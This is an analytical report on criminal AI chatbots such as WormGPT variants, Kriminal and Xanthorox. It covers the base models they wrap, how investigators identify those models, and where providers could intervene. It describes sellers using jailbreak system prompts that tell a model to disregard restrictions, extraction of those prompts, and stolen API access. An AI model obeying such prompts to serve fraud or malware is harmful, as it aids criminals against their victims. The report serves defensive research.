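# How much criminal AI tools depend on which base model is available

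## What a criminal AI tool is made of

Criminal AI tools are chatbots, image generators and other generative AI programs that offenders use, rent or sell for fraud, malware, computer intrusion and sexual abuse imagery. The trade in them began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers nine underground marketplaces and forums and dates the first advertisement to April 12, 2023. Listings rose from two to twelve over that July and August. By early 2026, according to the security company Rapid7, sellers were marketing subscriptions, private support channels and delivery over Telegram. Nearly all of these products use a model that someone else trained, usually a legitimate company. That company's choices about what to release, and to whom, might affect how much crime the tools make possible.

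Buyers of a "criminal fine-tune" often get much less than an AI model that the seller has trained further on malware or scam scripts. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the creator of Xanthorox, a toolkit for hackers, claimed it used custom-built models on dedicated servers and did not rely on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google's investigators found it running on several outside AI products, including Google's own Gemini, and the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that criminals in general "struggle to develop custom models".

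The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University studied the leaked source code of another service, as reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). They found a freely downloadable model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to play an AI without restrictions. The service composed its answers from public articles on security. The automatic port scanning and self-rewriting viruses it advertised did not exist. About 200 of its roughly 4,000 registered users had paid.

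Branded services like these are also a small part of what offenders talk about. On Dread, a dark-web forum, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted 968 matches for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, against 109 for WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar names. The comparison is rough because the general-purpose list includes broad terms such as "GPT" and "LLM", and people can mention a tool without using it. But *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million underground posts and chat messages, similarly concluded that most adoption was of mainstream, legitimate products.

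### The parts

The base model is the trained model on which a seller builds everything else. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer set by training on huge amounts of text or images. Nobody in this trade seems able to make a competitive one, surely in part because they lack the money. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency to WormGPT, the best-known brand, over about two months of 2023. That would not pay for a serious attempt at training a base model. Sellers therefore take a model from elsewhere, and how they get it determines who controls it afterwards.

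A commercial model stays on its maker's servers or a partner's. The seller's software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface), and the maker can monitor the traffic, close the account or retire the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the maker loses most of its control once the model is downloaded. Makers fit their models with safeguards, meaning trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Someone who has a model on their own computer can remove the safeguards that came with it, but also has to pay to run it, and that cost is not trivial. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, notes that larger models generally give better results and need more computing resources.

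An uncensored model answers harmful requests because it was never trained to refuse them or has lost that training. Sellers also use the word as a slogan. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a recent example, Luciferus, a subscription service on a hacking forum. "Uncensored" does not mean the same as "open-weight". Lin and colleagues put two services, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, in their "uncensored" category although both called older OpenAI models through the company's API.

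Some sellers train a base model further on data they choose, producing a fine-tune. This need not be expensive. Hughes and colleagues point to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of retraining that works on consumer-grade hardware and has attracted communities of hobbyists. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, a LoRA of rank 8 learns two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they hold about 65,500 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full grid, and the software adds their product to the original. The fine-tune is tied to its base model, because a correction to one model's parameters is generally useless on another's. The seller owns the fine-tune outright, but replacing it means doing the training again.

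The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every user request, takes far less work to produce. In the leaked Mistral service, it was mostly the system prompt that made an ordinary model look criminal. A seller can rewrite one in an afternoon, and a rival can copy it. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, obtained the whole system prompt of Kriminal, a chatbot for criminals, by asking the chatbot for it. The only real difficulty is trial and error, since wording that gets past one model's refusals may fail on another.

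A criminal AI tool also has an interface, which consists of the site or app where customers type and the software that connects the model to other programs. Hughes and colleagues rightly insist on separating this tooling from the model, because the same model can do much more when software feeds it the relevant files and acts on its output. An impressive feature may therefore depend little on the base model. Much of the tooling is free. Google Threat Intelligence Group found four open-source products inside Xanthorox. Sellers usually rely on hosting that someone else owns, and they can lose it. Two of the services that Lin and colleagues followed, BadGPT and EscapeGPT, became unreachable when their hosting sites shut down.

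Payment is mostly off the shelf as well. Kriminal has a cryptocurrency checkout styled like the payment company Stripe's, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). A seller dropped by one payment processor can open an account with another. Winning back customers is probably harder, because buyers have good reason to be wary. Lin and colleagues paid for three services and never received access. When Cisco Talos negotiated for FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency for a "crack" to get past the login page. Products like that have no base model, and any count of criminal tools that relies on advertisements will include some of them.

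Price is a poor guide to how a criminal AI tool is built. Lin and colleagues found that services relying on a jailbreak prompt, text that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, often cost less than those they classed as fine-tuned. But sellers in the Positive Technologies study asked $60 to $700 for access to disguised general-purpose models. Kriminal starts at $12.99 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). At the top end, The Record reported private setups at €5,000.

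### Three constructions

A wrapper is a product that passes users' requests to another party's model, usually with added instructions. Kriminal is a wrapper around a commercial model. ThreatDown found that it buys answers from AI companies and resells them, using xAI's Grok by default. The leaked service that Russian researchers studied is a wrapper around an unmodified open-weight model. In a true fine-tune, somebody has changed the model's parameters. That person need not be a criminal, since a seller can put a wrapper around an uncensored model that a hobbyist or a company published. True fine-tunes are rarer than the advertising implies, but researchers at the security firm Cato told The Record of some evidence that criminals are recruiting AI experts to make custom uncensored models.

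It is hard to say how much rarer fine-tuning is than prompting. Lin and colleagues called prompting the predominant approach among their 212 samples, but 198 of those came from Poe and FlowGPT, two public platforms where people build an application by choosing an existing model and writing a prompt for it. Prompting was therefore bound to be the most common approach there. Of the 14 services for sale on underground markets, they listed three as using jailbreak prompts, five as using uncensored models and one as using a censored model, and gave no entry for the other five.

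Inkwell, an invented tool, shows why the way a criminal AI tool is built matters. It drafts fake supplier invoices and the emails that go with them for 300 subscribers, who pay $80 a month. Then its base model becomes unavailable.

If Inkwell is a wrapper around a commercial model, losing access to that model stops it working for all 300 subscribers at once. The seller looks for another model and may find one within hours. Gateway software puts many makers' models behind a single API, so switching can be as simple as changing a line in a settings file. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group linked to China using tools of this kind. Reworking the system prompt for the new model takes longer, so Inkwell might lose a few days and some customers.

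Something close to this happened on January 4, 2024, when OpenAI retired two older models and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. OpenAI still sold other models, so the sellers could conceivably have switched, yet Lin and colleagues found all three tools still unavailable that March. The newer models may have refused too many requests. Or the sellers may not have cared. Buyers of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT paid once for the source code, $150 and $10 respectively, and a seller who already has the money has little reason to repair the tool, even if the repair is cheap.

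If Inkwell is instead a wrapper around an unmodified open-weight model, the model "disappears" only in the sense that its maker takes down the download page. The seller's copy still works, so subscribers notice nothing. A seller who rents a hosted copy from a cloud company could lose access to it, but can run the same files somewhere else. Inkwell suffers later, if at all, when the maker releases no successor and competitors move to newer models.

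Inkwell is a fine-tune of an open-weight model, so it is also unaffected on Monday. When the seller later wants to move to a stronger base, the training data carry over but the altered parameters do not, so the seller has to train and test again. A fine-tune of a commercial model, which some model makers have sold as a service on their own servers, is more exposed. If the base is withdrawn, the seller loses the fine-tune too and keeps only the data.

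### What "depend" can mean

Saying that Inkwell depends on its base model could mean at least three things, and people who argue about open-weight releases do not always mean the same one.

Dependence could mean reliance on one named model. The test for this is to remove that model, leave every other model available, and see whether the tool recovers. The commercial wrapper would recover within a few days. The tool with a downloaded copy would hardly be affected, although if the maker had never released the model, the seller might have built a worse tool or built it later.

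Dependence on a base model could also mean dependence on a class of models, such as open-weight models or weakly safeguarded ones. The second class overlaps with the first but also includes commercial models that users can easily persuade to bypass their safeguards. A seller might have no preference among a dozen open-weight models and still go out of business if it lost them all. Seeing that seller switch from one open-weight model to another is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a particular model, but doesn't show whether it depends on the class. Only the loss of all or nearly all of the class would test that.

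A tool might instead depend on a level of capability. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with a model than without one. Marginal uplift, the gain from one particular model over the best remaining alternative, can be close to zero even when uplift is large. Drafting a plausible invoice email takes only a modest model, so Inkwell could run on one that is several years old. If the seller then adds a feature that searches a company's software for flaws nobody has reported, a modest model may be no use, and Inkwell would need a strong one, regardless of who made that model or how users reach it.

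How much an AI tool helps a criminal depends on the user as well as the model. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. People who could already program used the AI tools to check errors and replace cheat sheets. The leaked Mistral service, which retold public articles, may have given its 200 paying customers little more than a search engine would.

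The evidence can therefore support a different answer for each meaning of "depend", even for a single tool. The original version of Inkwell, which runs on a downloaded model, could keep working after the loss of any one model but stop working if every open-weight model disappeared and the commercial ones kept refusing. It could also gain nothing from a more capable model.

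## How investigators identify the model behind a tool

To predict what would happen to Inkwell if a model disappeared, investigators have to know which model it runs on. Sellers have good reasons to hide this. Customers paying $120 a month might leave if they learned that they were renting GPT-3.5 with added instructions, and the model's maker could close the account. Investigators use five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: source code, network traffic, confirmation by the model's maker, comparison of outputs, and the tool's description of itself.

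### Source code and network traffic

Source code is the best evidence because it contains the line that calls the model. Lin and colleagues read the code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT and found that they called older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 respectively, without a jailbreak prompt. The 2026 leak gave Russian researchers similar access to the service built on Mistral's model. An investigator who also has the model files can compare the model's internals with those of known models. The paper *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, a method that gives two models the same inputs and compares the activity in their internal layers. A close match indicates that one is a fine-tune or a compressed copy of the other.

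Code can still mislead investigators about which model a tool uses. A leaked copy may be older than the version customers use, and the model name in the code is only a label on a request, which may go to a reseller who answers it with a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints, each a model sold by one of three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. When the researchers requested OpenAI's GPT-5, two of the resellers returned text that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These were not criminal services, but a criminal seller who bought from such a reseller would have "GPT-5" in the code and might well believe the tool ran on it. Investigators could detect an outdated copy by running the code and following its requests, but this would not show whether a reseller had substituted another model.

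An investigator without the code can use the service and record the traffic between the browser and the seller's server. EscapeGPT's requests contained the text "model=gpt-3.5-turbo" and "jailbreak=gpt-evil". This is fairly good evidence, since most customers never look at the requests. But the recording doesn't show what the server sends on, and the server may ignore the model name or replace it. If an investigator changes the name and the answers stay the same, the field is probably no longer used.

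Some operators also rename their models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had relabelled two open-weight models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Users' discussions revealed the models' real names.

### Confirmation by the model's maker

The maker of a commercial model can examine evidence that outsiders can't, including the account, payments and prompts. Google was therefore well placed to contradict the creator of Xanthorox, who denied using its models. A well-documented confirmation from the maker may be better evidence than browser traffic, because it covers the part of a request's path that browser traffic doesn't show. However, outsiders usually can't repeat the check.

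A maker's denial that its model is behind a tool is weaker evidence than its confirmation. A seller can use stolen keys, spread requests over many accounts or go through a reseller, and the maker may not recognize that the activity comes from one seller. The maker of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies. Source code or payment records pointing to another company would count against a confirmation. Uninterrupted service after the maker closed the accounts it had identified would also count against it, although the seller might have had spare accounts.

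### Comparing outputs

A program can learn to tell models apart by how they write. Lin and colleagues built one for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, three services whose underlying models they could not identify by other means. The six candidates were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 and the open-weight models GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The researchers sent each candidate 20 requests for malicious code, repeating each request six times at each of 21 temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's wording is). Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 responses.

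Software turned each response into a list of numbers, treating prose and code separately, and a neural network learned which numbers went with which model. The researchers tested the network by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on four fifths of the responses and testing it on the rest. About 87% of the responses it assigned to a model came from that model (precision), and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's responses (recall). It matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.

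It could not have named a model outside the six. A classifier of this kind typically gives each candidate *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₆)]

The classifier picks the model with the largest share. It has no "none of these" option, so it attributes a response from a seventh model to whichever of the six candidates the response most resembles, sometimes with high confidence. The figure of 0.87 applies only to responses that came from one of the six. If there is a 30% chance that a service runs on something else, the chance that the classifier identifies its model correctly is about 0.7 × 0.87, or 61%.

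The choice of candidate models matters a lot. Lin and colleagues picked the models most exploited by the tools they had already examined, which is sensible but biases the result towards what they had already found. They left out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models, although 22 of the public projects in the same study used them. The training responses also seem to have come from the bare models, without the jailbreak prompts that a seller might add.

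Still, all three results matched what the researchers had learned from traffic or from the operators' own statements. Random guessing among six models would have a 1 in 216 chance of matching all three. The classifier is more convincing as a check on a particular claim than as a way to identify an unknown model.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes software that identifies models using an expandable database rather than a fixed list. It sends a chatbot up to eight chosen questions, converts the answers into a numerical signature and finds the nearest signature in the database. New models can be added without retraining the software, and a signature far from every entry may come from a model that isn't in the database. A version with a fixed list identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. In a controlled test of the same software, Zhang and colleagues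 measured 96% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the claimed model was in use and missed 5% of substitutions. They caution that a match "supports but does not prove" the model's identity.

Checking a claimed identity is much easier than naming an unknown model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly gave 165 models trivial requests with one-word answers, such as picking a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favors different answers. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 42 all 30 times. Bruckner compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models give the same answers equally often and 1 when they have no answers in common.

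Bruckner's test of claimed identities had an equal error rate of 7.3%: at one threshold, it rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. An investigator who compared an unknown model with all 165 entries at that threshold could expect about 12 false matches. When Bruckner instead assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, 59.5% of the assignments were correct, compared with 18.4% by chance.

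Further training can hide a model's origin. One of the models Bruckner tested, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that Nvidia had heavily retrained, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also describes inferring a model's lineage from its outputs as an unsolved problem. This makes research on crime harder, because outside evidence is most needed when a seller has actually fine-tuned a model. A model that has been renamed but not retrained is easier to identify. Bruckner found that one vendor's flagship, supposedly built in-house, was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model.

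None of these newer tests involved a criminal service, and the methods would probably do worse on one. Bruckner's method requires control of the system prompt, which a wrapper's customers do not have. LLMmap relies partly on how a model refuses harmful requests, which is the behaviour criminal sellers most want to change. Any match based on outputs is also provisional, because a model added to the comparison later may fit better.

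Even when investigators identify the model correctly, they may not be able to tell how well the tool works. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three passed the identity check. On a medical exam, they scored about 37%, against 84% for the same model bought from Google. The resellers may have reduced the computing time for each answer.

### Asking the tool

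Asking a chatbot which model it is is easy, but the answer is weak evidence. When Pasquini and colleagues tried it, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered DeepMind, and SOLAR-10.7B answered GPT-3. Models trained on text from OpenAI's models often pick up OpenAI's name. Only one of the models tested, an early Mistral, gave its exact version. An operator can also write any name into the system prompt. The answers are still somewhat useful for output comparison, because a wrong answer can be as distinctive as a right one. The most effective question of this type was "Who created you?"

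Sellers' statements need the same caution, though their motives make some more believable than others. DarkGPT's chat page said the tool used Davinci-003, which is more believable than a boast about a custom model because it made the product look ordinary. Any of the other four kinds of evidence can overturn a seller's claim.

### The Malla study

The 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to name the models behind criminal services. Stronger models have since replaced every one it names. The researchers used 145 keywords to collect 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and by hand, which left 25 listings advertising 14 services. They got two free samples from sellers and bought seven more.

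| Service | Main evidence | Base model named |
|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | Source code | Davinci-002 |
| Evil-GPT | Source code | Davinci-003 |
| BadGPT | Network traffic | GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | Page on a hosting platform | GPT-3.5 |
| EscapeGPT | Network traffic, classifier | GPT-3.5 |
| DarkGPT | Statement on its chat page, classifier | Davinci-003 |
| FreedomGPT | Operator's statement and download link, classifier | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored |
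| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Samples that used jailbreak prompts | None |
| WormGPT, FraudGPT, BLACKHATGPT | Paid for, never received | None |
| DarkBERT | Seller refused the sale | None |
| DarkBARD | No sample | None |

Six of the seven services whose base model the researchers could identify used OpenAI models, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. XXXGPT's seller hosted a demonstration copy on the platform Poe and could have run the paid version on something else. The evidence that DarkGPT used an OpenAI model was weak at first, but the service failed after OpenAI retired the Davinci models, as it would have if it depended on them.

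Finding OpenAI models behind six of the seven identified services also leaves OpenAI's overall share uncertain. If all 14 services existed, that share could have been anywhere from six of 14 (43%) to 13 of 14 (93%). The identified services may not be typical of the rest, because a wrapper around a commercial model often leaves that model's name in code or traffic, while a seller running a downloaded model on a private server may leave no name.

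Lin and colleagues identified the 198 public projects by first searching Poe and FlowGPT with 73 keywords, which turned up 749 candidate applications. They discarded those whose descriptions a text classifier did not flag as suspicious, then sent malicious requests to the rest, three times each. An application counted if at least one answer in three was usable. With such a low threshold, some of these projects must have been unreliable as criminal tools.

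The platforms' own pages listed each project's model. Of the 198 projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, 14 used Claude-instant, six used GPT-4 and two used Claude-2-100k, making 196 that used commercial models. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, which is open-weight. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular because it had no query limits and more jailbreak prompts were circulating for it. But people on these platforms can only choose from the models on offer, so the figures are weak evidence about what criminals use elsewhere.

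### How well the tools worked

Lin and colleagues put 31 malicious requests to each of the nine services they had obtained, three times each. When they asked for malicious code, 67% of EscapeGPT's responses contained code that would compile, meaning it was at least valid enough for a computer to process. The figure was 22% for BadGPT and 5% for XXXGPT. All three apparently ran on GPT-3.5, so the roughly thirteenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates presumably arose because some jailbreak prompts got past the model's refusals far more often than others. Price was a poor guide to performance. BadGPT cost $120 a month, while Evil-GPT cost a one-off $10 and produced code that would compile in 57% of its responses.

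The researchers asked the services for programs exploiting two published flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. Of the 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. On WebGoat, a training platform with deliberately weak security, seven of 39 compiled programs succeeded, counting some written for a third flaw. The services could evidently produce generic attacks but could not adapt them to a real target.

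The services' phishing was not especially persuasive either. In a survey of 83 US adults, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The survey left out sender addresses and web addresses, which people normally use to spot a fake, so it tested only the wording and design.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in real attacks and found none, but their test was weak. They searched for malicious code by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if a single character of the code does. For phishing, they looked for emails that closely resembled samples they had generated, and they had only 71 real emails to compare. Both searches would have missed an offender who typed a different request.

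A direct comparison of four models gives better evidence of how much the base model matters. Davinci-003 produced malicious code that compiled in 57% of responses and Davinci-002 in 52%. The open-weight models did worse, with 47% for Pygmalion-13B and 17% for Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. Neither open-weight model produced a valid phishing page, while the OpenAI models did so in 20% and 13% of attempts. The choice of model made little difference to the readability of emails, with at least 87% of each model's emails passing. Davinci-002's emails got past a spam filter much more often, apparently because they were short. The commercial models therefore did better, but only narrowly on some tasks, and the comparison covers only two models of each kind.

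### The dispute over EscapeGPT

Published accounts differ on which model ran EscapeGPT, one of the services in the table. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which shares three authors with the earlier Malla study, repeats a report that it ran on GPT-J. The only source cited is the seller's Hack Forums thread, which the Malla study also cites and whose title advertises a "jailbreak GPT". The Malla study lists EscapeGPT under uncensored models in one table, but its text describes a jailbreak prompt on GPT-3.5.

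EscapeGPT seems much more likely to have run on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-J. The name GPT-3.5 appeared in its traffic, and the classifier chose that model when GPT-J was also an option. Lin and colleagues also extracted part of EscapeGPT's hidden instructions, which resembled a publicly available jailbreak prompt. GPT-J would hardly have needed one, since the 2025 paper itself classes it as uncensored. The seller could have used GPT-J at some other time, but neither paper offers evidence of a switch. Counting EscapeGPT among the services that use jailbreak prompts changes the study's totals from five uncensored services and three using jailbreak prompts to four of each.

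### What threat reports miss

Security companies and model makers publish much of what outsiders know about criminal AI tools, and their position affects what they report. A security company sells protection against the threats it describes, so it gains when a tool sounds new and dangerous. Its findings should be checked for that reason, but those that make a threat look less serious are more credible because they go against its commercial interest. For example, ThreatDown concluded that Kriminal was mostly Grok, which made the product look less impressive.

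Model makers mainly see misuse on their own platforms. Google can find misuse of Gemini in its logs, but a tool running on a downloaded model leaves no record there. A collection of model makers' reports will therefore make commercial models look more dominant among criminal tools than they are.

Researchers who search forums and marketplaces see only what people advertise. A gang that builds a tool for its own use has no reason to list it, and that tool may be better than anything on sale. Cautious sellers are also harder to study. DarkBERT's vendor became suspicious and refused to sell when Lin and colleagues asked about the tool's capabilities and performance. The services researchers manage to buy probably come from the least careful sellers.

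Some advertised services may not exist. Three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, took Lin and colleagues' money and delivered nothing, although their websites promised automatic access once a cryptocurrency payment cleared. Forum users reported the same experience with WormGPT, and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD were accused of fraud. None of these complaints appeared on the listings, and 24 of the 25 listings were still up when the study ended in March 2024.

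The base model behind WormGPT, the best-known criminal AI service, is among the least certain. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes WormGPT among services that "claim to use GPT-J-6B", and its source is again the seller's forum thread. WormGPT did take in money, and some customers may have received a working product. But anyone who counts it among criminal tools built on open-weight models is relying on the word of a seller who took the researchers' payment and sent them nothing.

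## Criminal tools that call commercial models

A criminal service that uses a commercial model has to send its customers' requests to a company that prohibits them. Kriminal, the chatbot that runs mostly on xAI's Grok, does this with every message. When a customer types a request on Kriminal's website, Kriminal's server adds its system prompt before the request and sends both to xAI, through an account that the operators top up with credit. Grok generates an answer on xAI's computers, and Kriminal passes it to the customer under its own label, "NEXUS".

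ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reconstructed this arrangement from code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists Kriminal's AI suppliers next to links to their billing pages. Customers pay 10 cents for an answer from Grok and 15 cents for one from Anthropic's Claude, though the code does not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude. The code names versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when ThreatDown asked, so the evidence for the supplier is much better than for the version.

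### Where the provider can intervene

xAI can turn the operators away when they open an account, block a request before Grok processes it, train Grok to refuse, or screen the answer before it leaves. It can also close the account later. xAI receives the full text of each request, and Kriminal's requests all carry the same system prompt, so they should be fairly easy to find once somebody has reported the wording.

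All of the customers' requests reach xAI through Kriminal, so xAI has no direct way to tell a curious teenager from a fraud gang. ThreatDown notes that each of Kriminal's suppliers sees only its own part of the business. The payment processor sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what it bought. ThreatDown concludes, correctly, that no single company can act on the whole operation, but xAI could remove the model Kriminal relies on most without seeing the rest of the operation. xAI's terms ban reselling Grok's answers, but SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that there was no public information on whether xAI had acted against the accounts.

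A seller who wants to keep an account with a model provider has to restrain customers. Trend Micro argues that a detailed malicious request is more likely to attract the provider's attention than a vague one, and that web browsing adds to the risk. Trend Micro sells filters that detect such requests, so it has an interest in the argument. Xanthorox, the toolkit whose creator claimed to have built its models, was advertised on darknet forums but forbade customers to make phishing sites or clone banks, and threatened to terminate the accounts of those who tried. The seller may have wanted to avoid prosecution as well as losing access to Google's models.

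Xanthorox also had no working web access. Its website had a switch for internet access, but it only produced an error message, so the seller may have failed to get the feature working. Trend Micro suggests that the seller left it out for fear of detection. This is doubtful, because Kriminal runs on commercial models and still sells live web search, which it buys from a separate company.

### Two tools called WormGPT

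Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original service closed in August 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a Cato Networks study, examines two of these later products. A user called xzin0vich advertised one on the hacking forum BreachForums in October 2024, and a user called keanu advertised the other there in February 2025. Both ran as Telegram chatbots, and xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members. Cato gained access to both chatbots.

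Each chatbot wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from a Windows 11 computer. The study reports no test of whether the scripts worked. It focused mainly on the underlying model each chatbot used.

When the researchers pressed keanu's chatbot for its underlying model, it named Grok. A few days later it disclosed its system prompt. A few days after that it disclosed a different one, to which keanu had added instructions against disclosure. Simonovich concluded that keanu was sending requests to Grok's API and using the system prompt to get past Grok's refusals. This is plausible, and the quick change to the prompt is consistent with a wrapper, but all of the evidence came from the chatbot. The study has no source code, network traffic or confirmation from xAI.

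The evidence that xzin0vich's chatbot ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, is somewhat stronger. Its system prompt included the instruction that WormGPT "should not answer the standard Mixtral model", and whoever wrote it had little reason to mention Mixtral while using something else. The chatbot's answers also included technical details that match Mixtral, such as the use of two "experts" for each token (piece of text) and eight key-value heads. Experts are sets of parameters, only some of which Mixtral uses at a time, and key-value heads are components that help a model refer back to earlier text.

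Simonovich had "high confidence" in the identification, but the technical details support it less than they seem to. A chatbot generally cannot inspect its own structure, so it may be repeating something it read in training. Other open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3, also have eight key-value heads. The study also does not establish whether xzin0vich ran Mixtral on a private machine or rented it from a hosting company, which matters because only a hosting company could have cut the service off.

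The least certain claim is that the model was fine-tuned. Simonovich called it "likely" that xzin0vich had trained the model further on illicit data, but wrote in the conclusion only that the sellers were "potentially" doing so, and gave no direct evidence. A simple test would be to give an ordinary copy of Mixtral the same system prompt and requests. If its answers were about as useful, there would be little reason to think anyone had fine-tuned xzin0vich's version.

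### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's creator announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The web version cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. An advanced package, at $2,500 a year, included custom fine-tuning, early access to new features and support at any hour. The creator said the product was for ethical hacking and security research, and promised to keep users' data away from outsiders.

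Trend Micro tested Xanthorox with requests a criminal might make. Xanthorox did well at programming. The researchers asked for one program to run a hidden payload and another to disguise web code, and judged both effective and easy to follow. Xanthorox did badly at almost everything that needed current information. It could not search the web or the dark web, had no information on reasonably recent software vulnerabilities, and had no stolen data to offer, although it would write code to sort such data.

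The researchers did not ask for phishing sites, because of the seller's ban. They also did not test Agentex, a version that supposedly turns a description of ransomware into a finished program. They had seen it only in a demonstration video.

The researchers obtained the system prompt by asking for it. The prompt instructed the model to disregard restrictions and play a flirtatious female character, a character Trend Micro thought might be there for "the customer's amusement or annoyance". A seller who had really built an uncensored model would not have needed to tell it to disregard restrictions.

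The researchers then asked Xanthorox to summarize the data used to fine-tune it. Over several attempts, its answers described material meant to suppress refusals and establish the same character. Trend Micro concluded that the fine-tune did nothing else, so Xanthorox was only as capable as its base model. Xanthorox also lacked information about recent vulnerabilities, which supports the view that it had no specialist technical training. But a model cannot reliably report its training data, and the summary closely matched the system prompt. The summary may have paraphrased that prompt, in which case there may have been no fine-tune at all.

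In response to the same kind of questioning, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro as its base model and gave the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, as 72,000 tokens. Trend Micro inferred from these answers that the model was Gemini Pro 1.0. The inference is weak because it rests on the tool's own statements and because Google designed Gemini 1.0 for about 32,000 tokens.

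It is much more certain that Xanthorox used Google's models than which version it used. When Trend Micro sent Google its findings, the company replied that it had investigated and that Xanthorox "was accessing our models" in violation of its policies. At least some requests from customers who had paid for privacy were therefore going to Google. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google had disabled all the accounts it had identified, along with the associated projects in AI Studio, its website for developers.

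Closing the accounts may not have ended Xanthorox. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), last updated that June, still discusses it as a current product and reproduces its price list, although Rapid7 does not say it bought or tested the service. If Xanthorox was still working, an obvious explanation is that the other companies' AI products it used kept it running.

### Stolen and resold access

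Kriminal's operators apparently pay for at least some of the answers they resell. Other offenders rely on stolen access to commercial models, through stolen keys, hijacked accounts or resold subscriptions. Rapid7 says free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market.

An API key is a string of characters that a provider uses to identify which customer to bill, so anyone who copies the key can spend that customer's money. A session token keeps a person logged in to a website, and a thief who copies it may be able to get in without a password. Malware known as infostealers takes both from infected computers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an analysis by the identity-security company Okta of a file of stolen data covering 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology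 and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys.

More recently, InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) reported that the security company SpyCloud had counted more than 130,000 infections since August with WardenStealer, an infostealer that looks for AI credentials among other things. Many of the victims may have had no AI account worth stealing.

Resellers can also build a supply of model access without hacking anyone. One, called Poison Claude, collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new customers and used them to sell cheap access to Claude. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Over a month of monitoring an AI video company's free trial, Okta logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses.

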